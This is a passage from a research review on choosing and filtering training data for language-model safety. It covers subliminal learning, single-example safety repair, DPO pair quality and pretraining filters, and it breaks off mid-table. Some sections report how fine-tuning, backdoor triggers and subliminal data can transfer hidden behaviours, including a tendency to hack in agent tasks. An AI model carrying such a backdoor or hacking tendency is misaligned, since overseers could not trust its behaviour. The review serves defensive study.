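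The results in the lower half of the table are a bigger problem for prevention. A developer has to filter the data before training, when the model is still undamaged, and the scores at that stage were close to chance.

These results don't contradict SafeTulu, because the two experiments test different things. In the insecure-code experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the scoring model and changed the source of the reference answers. They did not train any model on the filtered code. For SafeTulu, they kept the scoring model and the reference set and changed the target model. The insecure-code result is therefore a reason to be cautious about using another model's answers as a reference set, but it is little evidence about whether one model's ranking suits another target.

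The link between insecure code and harmful answers is also less direct than the one SafeTulu relies on, and Reddy and colleagues think this makes the link more specific to the model. In addition, a filter that removes a fifth of the pool can help even if its ranking is only moderately accurate.

A larger scoring model is not always better. Reddy and colleagues repeated the insecure-code test with five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder that had not trained on the insecure code:

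| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.507 | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 0.552 |

With 12,000 code examples, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.005, so the drop at 32 billion parameters is probably not due to which examples were chosen. A different set of harmful answers might still change how the models rank. The smallest model was barely better than chance on insecure code, yet a Qwen 3 model of nearly the same size successfully scored the data for SafeTulu. A model's result on insecure code is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will filter an instruction dataset.

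As with SEAL, the experiments lack a version of SafeTulu scored with each target model's own gradients. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the smaller gains for Llama and Olmo come from a loss in transfer or just from differences between the target models.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers have studied transfer from small to large models more thoroughly for general performance than for safety. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the largest model a low loss.

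The small models generally responded to changes in the data much as the largest model did, even on some tasks where they did no better than guessing. This included a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest. Agreement was weakest for the smallest model, which used 370 times less compute. Its losses followed the large model's on four of the six test sets, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

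Choosing individual examples was more sensitive to the size of the small model. Khaddaj and colleagues used models of 125 million parameters or more to estimate how much each training example would help on a task, then used those estimates to select pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. Every selection beat random data, but the benefit began to shrink when the scoring model used a quarter of the larger model's compute. That corresponds to about half the larger model's size, because compute in their setup grows roughly with the square of model size. Agreement between two models on whole datasets is therefore weak evidence that they will select the same examples.

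Scores for individual examples can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to transfer. In an experiment with image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues used influence scores to predict how removing training images would change their largest model's losses. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was about 0.21 with the largest model's own scores and 0.19 with scores from a model 1,000 times smaller. Most of the error came from the scoring method and randomness in training, which a larger scoring model would not fix.

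When researchers use a small model to choose data for a larger one, the small model's learning rate can matter as much as its size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 pretraining datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They ranked the datasets by the validation loss of small models, then trained larger models of up to 1 billion parameters with settings tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the small and larger models' results was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

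Wang and colleagues explain this with the effect of a single training step. To a second-order approximation, a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by

−ηa + ½η²c

where a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and c depends on the curvature of the loss. At a low learning rate the first term dominates, and at a higher one the curvature can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, a larger fall in loss is better:

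| Invented dataset | a | c | Change in loss at η = 0.01 | Change in loss at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 40 | −0.028 | −0.10 |
| Second | 2 | 10 | −0.0195 | −0.15 |

The first dataset is better at the low learning rate and the second at the high one. Gradient filters such as SimpleLoRIF use only the first term, so their ranking is most reliable when the learning rate is low. Fine-tuning at higher learning rates also tends to damage safety more, so the ranking may be least reliable when filtering is most needed.

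A low learning rate may not work as well for choosing safety data. Wang and colleagues predicted the lowest validation loss that a larger model could reach after tuning, and the settings that give the lowest loss are not necessarily the safest. Both studies also covered pretraining, not the fine-tuning of aligned models, and neither measured refusals. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan and colleagues made a much larger step, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but measured only conversation quality.

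### Hidden signals in model-written data

The effect of a training example sometimes depends on which model wrote it. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

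Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random parameters, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that transfer can occur without one, but is much weaker between unrelated models. They trained small Pythia and OLMo models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted the students that favoured the animal more than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

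| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse.

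Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for why the effect is mostly specific to one model. In their account, a prompt about loving owls acts like a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations along such a direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar direction in order to predict those numbers, and if it is the same model as the teacher, that direction also produces a preference for owls. In another model, the numbers don't correspond to that direction. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own trait directions to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

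Subliminal learning can transfer harmless traits, such as an animal preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it can also transfer a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent, though the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

Subliminal learning can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt, the trained model's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time. Without a system prompt, they did so only 12.9% of the time, close to the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 or after full fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues did find it after full fine-tuning of a small Pythia model, so it can't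 be only a by-product of LoRA.

The main risk for data selection is that a filter will pass such data as harmless. A content filter has only numbers to check, and a scoring model from another family may also miss the trait because the numbers have little effect on that model. The risk is greatest when a company generates training data with its own model, filters the data with a cheaper model from another family, and then trains a model from the same backbone as the generator. Nobody seems to have tested a safety filter in this situation, but the results on subliminal learning suggest using the backbone as the scoring model.

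Even the backbone's own gradients might not be enough to filter the data. Blank and colleagues found that the component of the gradient along the teacher's direction is small but consistent, and that much larger gradients in a few parameters can hide it. The signal builds up over thousands of examples, so it might be too weak in any one example for a filter to remove that example. In that case, a developer would do better to judge the generated dataset as a whole, starting with whether the model that wrote it was safe.

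## Choosing safety examples: how many, which ones and in what order

A developer who can't find every example that makes a model less safe can add examples of safe behaviour instead. Some developers do this during pretraining, but most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early demonstration, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) turned harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data into instructions and had a language model write safe responses. Adding these examples to ordinary instruction data made the fine-tuned models safer, even when the examples amounted to only a few per cent of that data. Adding too many made the models refuse more harmless requests.

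### A share of the data or a fixed number?

A few per cent of 20,000 examples is a few hundred. But 2.5% of a pool the size of Tulu 3 would be about 23,500, more than nine times the 2,483 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. If a few hundred are enough at any scale, adding them takes almost no extra effort.

The most detailed figures come from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They chose these at random or with a "behaviour-aware" method, which takes only refusals of harmful requests and draws equally from each category of harm. The table shows the ASR on SALAD-Bench for harmful requests strengthened with jailbreak techniques. Without any safety examples, the ASR was about 58%.

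| Safety examples added | Relative to the Alpaca data | Random choice | Behaviour-aware choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing carefully helps most when there are few examples. About 200 random examples would do as well as 150 chosen ones, and by 500 the difference is less than a point. Over-refusal also rose as the number grew. (The paper's abstract credits its best result to 0.05% additional data, but the matching figure in its results comes from 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

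Pham and colleagues always used the same 20,000 Alpaca examples, so the effect of the share of safety examples can't be separated from the effect of their number. They warn that results may differ with much smaller or larger datasets.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) partially tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They added Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples at 3% to two datasets, Alpaca (52,000 instructions) and SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries). This added about 1,560 examples to Alpaca and 480 to SAMSum. On a Llama-2-7B model that they had aligned themselves, the additions lowered the share of harmful answers from 32.3% to 21.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 29.7% to 2.7% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. The reduction was much smaller for Alpaca, even though it had the same share of safety examples and about three times as many.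 This may be because Alpaca trains the model to comply with short instructions, and most harmful requests are also short instructions.

Timing could matter as much as quantity. In a simple model, each ordinary example moves an aligned model towards compliance by e, and each safety example undoes a fraction c of the movement so far. If a developer spreads m safety examples evenly among N ordinary ones, the movement settles near

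eN / (cm)

which depends only on the ratio of the two kinds. If the developer trains on the safety examples afterwards, the remaining movement is

eN(1 − c)^m

and each further safety example removes the same fraction of it. The table shows how many safety examples would keep the movement at 4, with e = 0.001 and c = 0.01.

| Ordinary examples | Safety examples, if mixed in | Safety examples, if added afterwards |
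|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 | 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 550 |

With a dataset 50 times larger, the developer needs 50 times as many safety examples when mixing them in, but only about 3.4 times as many when adding them afterwards. Real fine-tuning is less regular than this, but the number of safety examples needed may be proportional to the dataset's size when they are mixed in and nearly constant when they are added afterwards.

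### Repairing a model with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for a fixed number. They damaged aligned models by fine-tuning them, then trained each one on a single safety example, which paired a question about bypassing system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning and after the repair.

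| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Harmful examples with a backdoor trigger (trigger present in test) | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
| Answers that first refuse, then comply | 96.4 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 19.2 | 100.0 → 11.0 |
| SAMSum | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
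| SAMSum with 100 harmful examples | 99.1 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 17.0 | 99.1 → 10.6 |

The repair also worked after fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. Performance on the fine-tuned tasks never fell by more than 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained on the one example ten times, after choosing it from 256 candidates with a two-level method similar to SEAL's. The choice of example made some difference. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with an ASR of 95.2%, three general refusals each reduced the rate to 0.3% or less. Refusals about a specific kind of harm left it between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

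Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the gradients. In the four open models they examined, the 20 strongest components of a safety example's gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared magnitude. The main gradient directions for a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the whole candidate set. Different refusals therefore change the model in much the same way, so one example can replace many. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning disturbs only a thin pathway to refusal.

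There is less evidence on model size. Zhang and colleagues ran the full set of attacks only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also damaged Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 100 harmful examples each, and all three repairs converged within ten passes. For GPT-4.1, whose parameter count is not public, they used ten safety examples because the fine-tuning service requires at least that many. Its ASR fell from 12.4% to zero.

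They also prove that the number of steps needed for convergence doesn't depend on the number of parameters, provided that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. But the proof assumes that this condition still holds in larger models. It also covers only how fast the training loss falls, not whether learning to refuse one request makes a model refuse others.

A more practical concern is over-refusal, because the repair may have made the models more cautious than they were originally. Every repaired model in the table had a lower ASR than before any fine-tuning. The main results include task performance but not refusals of harmless requests. They rely on plainly worded harmful requests, apart from the backdoor trigger, and don't show whether the repair survives another round of fine-tuning.

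### Clean pairs and noisy pairs

Much safety training uses preference pairs, which consist of a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by increasing

[log π(preferred) − log π_ref(preferred)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)]

where π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. As this margin grows, the pair has less and less influence on training.

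Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested the widest range of pair counts of the experiments here. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 to 63,094 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two responses. They also trained it on a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response. The table shows the ASR for prompts that try to suppress refusals. Before training, this ASR was 34.9%.

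| Pairs | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | |

Results improve steadily in both columns, but 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones. Training on the full dataset, which includes all the filtered pairs, gave much worse results than training on the filtered pairs alone, so the other 57,688 pairs seem to have counteracted them. The unscreened data in the S-BDS experiments had a similar effect.

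The likely cause is that the safer of two responses can still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. Training on such a pair can make a harmful answer more probable. Anthropic's HH data had the opposite problem, since 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Across the two datasets, only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

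The effect of quantity is harder to judge because models given larger sets also trained for more steps. Guan and colleagues used two passes and batches of 256 pairs, or about 490 steps for the full dataset, 42 for the filtered one and at most two for 100 pairs. The smallest sets may have failed because the model barely trained on them. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues trained on their single example for ten passes. Extra training can't explain the filtered data's advantage over the full dataset, which had nearly 12 times as many steps.

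The filtered pairs also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests (69.2%, up from 47.6%). On the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, they lowered over-refusal from 10.8% to 8.8%. They also lowered that model's ASR from 29.7% to zero, while the full dataset lowered it only to 12.5%.

### Training from easy to hard

The order of the pairs can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* proposes Staged-Competence, a version of DPO that starts with the pairs a model finds easiest. To measure difficulty, the model first writes its own answer to each prompt. A small text-embedding model then compares this answer with the two responses in the pair:

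margin = similarity(own answer, safe response) − similarity(own answer, unsafe response)

Similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.5, and the pair is easy because the model already answers much as it should. Similarities of 0.2 and 0.9 give a margin of −0.7, and the pair is hard. The order therefore depends on the model, so a new target model has to answer every prompt before the pairs can be ordered for it.

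Staged-Competence sorts the pairs and divides them into three equal groups, which it uses one after another. Within a group, training begins with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. After a fraction t/T of the stage, the method draws from the easiest

c = √[(1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀²]

of the group, where c₀ is 0.01. A quarter of the way through, half of the pairs are available. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. This resets the DPO margin to zero, so the next pairs have their full influence.

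The researchers trained three models from which others had removed the ability to refuse. The table gives the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three training runs. The methods in the middle rows use only parts of the full recipe.

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
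| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Gradually admits harder pairs | Fixed | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, gradual within each | Updated | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

Staged-Competence also lowered the average ASR over five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed close to zero, and MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Neither updating the reference model nor gradually admitting harder pairs matched the full method on its own. But none of the five methods ordered pairs from hard to easy, so the benefit might come partly from grouping similar pairs rather than from the easy-to-hard order.

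The advantage of Staged-Competence over standard DPO seemed to grow with model size. On Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, it lowered the rate of harmful answers by a further 1.6, 13 and 29 percentage points. Under attack, the difference was about 5 points for the smallest model and 26 to 27 for the other two. The rate stayed between 2% and 8% with Staged-Competence but rose with model size under standard DPO.

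I would not extrapolate from this trend. Each size had a single training run, and a different developer removed the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals from the one who modified the two smaller models, so the starting points differ in more than size. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved far more than the Llama and Yi models of similar size, which gained about 8 points each.

The researchers then tested a larger dataset of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails instead of 10,931. The next table shows the average shares of harmful answers from single runs.

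| Training | Llama-3-8B, smaller dataset | Qwen3-8B, smaller dataset | Llama-3-8B, larger dataset | Qwen3-8B, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all data | 23.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Staged-Competence, half | 12.3 | 46.0 | Not reported | 24.4 |
| Staged-Competence, three-quarters | 10.3 | 16.1 | Not reported | 20.8 |
| Staged-Competence, all data | 11.4 | 4.0 | 65.6 | 23.2 |

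After Staged-Competence training on half of the larger dataset, Qwen gave harmful answers 24.4% of the time, compared with 58.5% after standard DPO on all of it. On the smaller dataset, Staged-Competence with half the data did worse than standard DPO. The researchers suggest that the method becomes more data-efficient as datasets grow.

A simpler explanation is that half of the larger training set may already be enough data for Qwen. That half contains about 18,000 pairs, twice as many as the whole smaller set, and using more made little difference. The missing comparison is standard DPO on half of the larger dataset, which would show whether standard DPO also works with less data.

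Both methods also produced less safe models on the larger dataset. With standard DPO, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 23.6% to 72.2%, and Staged-Competence lowered it by only 6.6 points. The researchers think the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from just 4,617 prompts, with almost ten pairs for each. As in Guan and colleagues' experiment, having more pairs did not make up for the noise in them.

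### Safety that lasts through the next task

Safety examples that work well at first can give little protection once someone fine-tunes the model again. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO models on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and then tried a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. The attack success rate rose from 1.3% to 41.0% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.7% to 86.9% on the 14-billion-parameter one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0% to 2.9%.

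Hsiung and colleagues found that the durability of safety training depends partly on how much the safety data resemble the later task. They trained pretrained models on general conversations and refusals of BeaverTails prompts. To choose the refusals, they ranked them by the average similarity between their activations and those of the examples in a later fine-tuning dataset. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on that dataset. Each table cell shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, first for Alpaca and then for SAMSum.

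| Target model | All 7,774 refusals | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.3 / 29.7 | 44.7 / 39.0 | 41.3 / 36.7 | 39.7 / 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.0 / 53.3 | 52.8 / 80.3 | 53.3 / 76.3 | 48.7 / 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.7 / 71.7 | 76.0 / 81.7 | 71.0 / 79.7 | 68.0 / 76.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.0 / 52.3 | 65.7 / 64.7 | 66.3 / 63.7 | 62.3 / 58.3 |
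| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.3 / 46.0 | 72.7 / 53.7 | 73.7 / 51.3 | 70.3 / 49.3 |

The least similar refusals beat random ones in all ten comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points. Most of the differences are within the noise of a test with about 300 requests, but their consistency suggests a real effect. The 10.33-point reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the most similar refusals, so it overstates the gain over random selection.

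Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety examples resemble later fine-tuning data, both use the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning overwrites the parameters that produce refusals. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, one aligned with refusals similar to those examples and the other with dissimilar refusals. After 15 steps, 83.3% of the first model's answers were harmful, compared with 78.0% of the second's. Both had passed 70% after five steps, so the choice of refusals did little to slow the damage.

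The full set of refusals gave better results than the 5,000 least similar to the later task in eight of the ten comparisons, with an average advantage of 5.6 points. The additional refusals were therefore worth including, even though they were the ones most similar to that task. A developer who already has a large safety dataset would probably lose protection by discarding them.

Selecting by similarity also requires knowing the later task. Refusals that differ from chat summaries may closely resemble maths problems or general instructions, so a set chosen for one customer could be a poor choice for the next. Hsiung and colleagues tested each subset only on the task they had chosen it for. If a fine-tuning dataset covers many tasks, a refusal can also closely resemble one of them and still have a low average similarity score. Hsiung and colleagues propose that a company keep several aligned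 models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's dataset. The comparison takes five to ten minutes on one GPU for datasets like theirs, but the company must repeat it for every new dataset.

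## Filtering pretraining data as models and corpora grow

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and the effect of safety examples often fades when the model is trained on its next task. A developer who controls pretraining can also keep dangerous text out of the corpus, so that the model never learns what it would have to refuse. But pretraining corpora are far larger than the data pools in the fine-tuning experiments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. At that size, the compute needed to score the data determines which filters are feasible.

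### Cheap scoring first

A pretraining filter usually works in stages, each passing only the doubtful documents to a slower one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which needs only ordinary processors. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus. The others, 8.4% of the pretraining documents, go to ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter model that classifies each one based on how it uses the terms.

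A much larger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, prepared both stages. It extracted the blocklist terms from research papers and labelled about 75,000 web documents as training examples for the classifier. A developer could also use such a judge as a third stage, but it would be expensive. Reading a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If a classifier with P_c parameters reads all D tokens of a corpus, its cost relative to training a model with P parameters is

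2 P_c D / (6 P D) = P_c / (3P)

The size of the corpus cancels out, so the result depends on how small the classifier is compared with the target model. The table applies this to the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token to train because of a memory-saving technique. The last row comes from the published accounts, and the others are estimates based on parameter counts.

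| What reads the documents | Compute relative to training the model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, every document | 245% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, only those the blocklist flags | 43% |
| ModernBERT-large, every document | 1.4% |
| ModernBERT-large, only those the blocklist flags | 0.25% |

Filtering, including preparation, took 0.83% as much compute as training. About two-thirds of this went to using Llama for labels and example documents, which was done once and needn't grow with the corpus. The filter took a larger share of GPU time. It occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. It probably used the chips much less efficiently than training did.

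Gradient and activation scores are also harder to use in pretraining because they are usually computed from an aligned model, and the target model's weights are still random when pretraining starts. A developer would have to use scores from another model, and as in fine-tuning, it is uncertain whether they would transfer.

### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. They repeated a few documents in the filtered runs so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Shorter training therefore can't explain differences between the filtered and unfiltered models.

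The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. The questions are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. One version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Another, the cloze version, hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

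| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

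Both filters brought the cloze score close to chance. On multiple choice, the models kept roughly half of their advantage over guessing, and some of what remained may come from tricks for answering such questions. General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it isn't evidence that filtering helps.

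The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. Ordinary data can also weaken refusals, but it can't restore facts that it doesn't contain.

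This resistance has limits, because the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and anyone able to run it could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, but so could a user with the same tool, so the model might add little.

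All of these models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge rather than refusals, left out instruction tuning, and did not report an attack success rate.

### A trend across model sizes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) varied model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

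They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. If an article about indoor farming has one sentence on bacteria that cause food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or drop the entire article, but a token filter can act on that sentence alone. The token filter either masks or removes the medical tokens. With masking, the model still reads them but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

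Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of tokens using the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model, then used those labels to train a small classifier for the full corpus. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

To measure the effect at each size, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. The ratio between the two is the compute slowdown. Suppose the unfiltered model's medical loss falls with compute C as A·C^(−a), and the filtered model's as B·C^(−b). The slowdown is then

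(B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

which grows with C whenever b is smaller than a. Rathi and Radford found that filtering did reduce the exponent. If b were half of a, for instance, using 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. For their 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

This is the best evidence here that a pretraining filter gets stronger with scale, but it covers a narrow range. Rathi and Radford gave each model the amount of data that makes best use of its compute, roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The corpus therefore grew with the model, from about 1.2 billion to 36 billion tokens, and the effects of the two can't be separated. Beam's corpus is about 660 times the size of the largest of these.

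The 7,000-fold slowdown also looks less certain than the 30-fold one. With data in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Unless smaller unfiltered models were also trained, estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown requires extending the curve below the smallest model.

The trend also describes loss on medical text, which is close to what the filter acts on directly. Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models were good enough for question-answering tests. Filtering brought their scores on two medical exams close to chance without noticeably hurting their performance in science outside biology. It is still unknown whether question-answering performance follows the same trend as loss.

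Filtering resisted fine-tuning better than RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the missing medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens with token removal as with RMU, and the gap widened with model size. Even so, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover that knowledge.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the main trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt. They also randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that, even with small models, a small increase from a low error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more medical text helped, but it somewhat reduced performance on everything else.

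### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering for behaviour differs from filtering for knowledge because a model can insult someone or agree to a harmful request without knowing any rare facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote much of the harmful text instead of only deleting it. They scored each document's safety from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two ratings, one from a small text-embedding classifier and one from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The model they were training had 1.7 billion parameters, so by the formula above, running Qwen on every token would take about 1.4 times as much compute as the training itself.

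Maini and colleagues then changed the corpus in several ways:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote harmful passages with an explanation of their context. A bare caption to a photograph of a lynching, for example, became a parent's conversation with a child about racist violence. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- Documents with a score of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a reasoned refusal. Some of these conversations then became articles about ethics.
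- A special tag marked harmful passages. During generation, a search method called SafeBeam could then drop continuations in which the model expected the tag to come next.

The full method lowered the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. General benchmark scores did not fall, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The experiment used a single model size and combined several changes, so it does not show how the results scale or how much filtering alone contributed. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from this project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They were also vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers.

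In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the model at 1.7 billion parameters and varied when these interventions began. Until then, each model trained only on text rated safe. The table shows the split of the 600 billion tokens and each model's average score on seven capability tests.

| Start of the safety changes | Tokens of safe text only | Tokens with the safety changes | Average capability score |
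|---|---|---|---|
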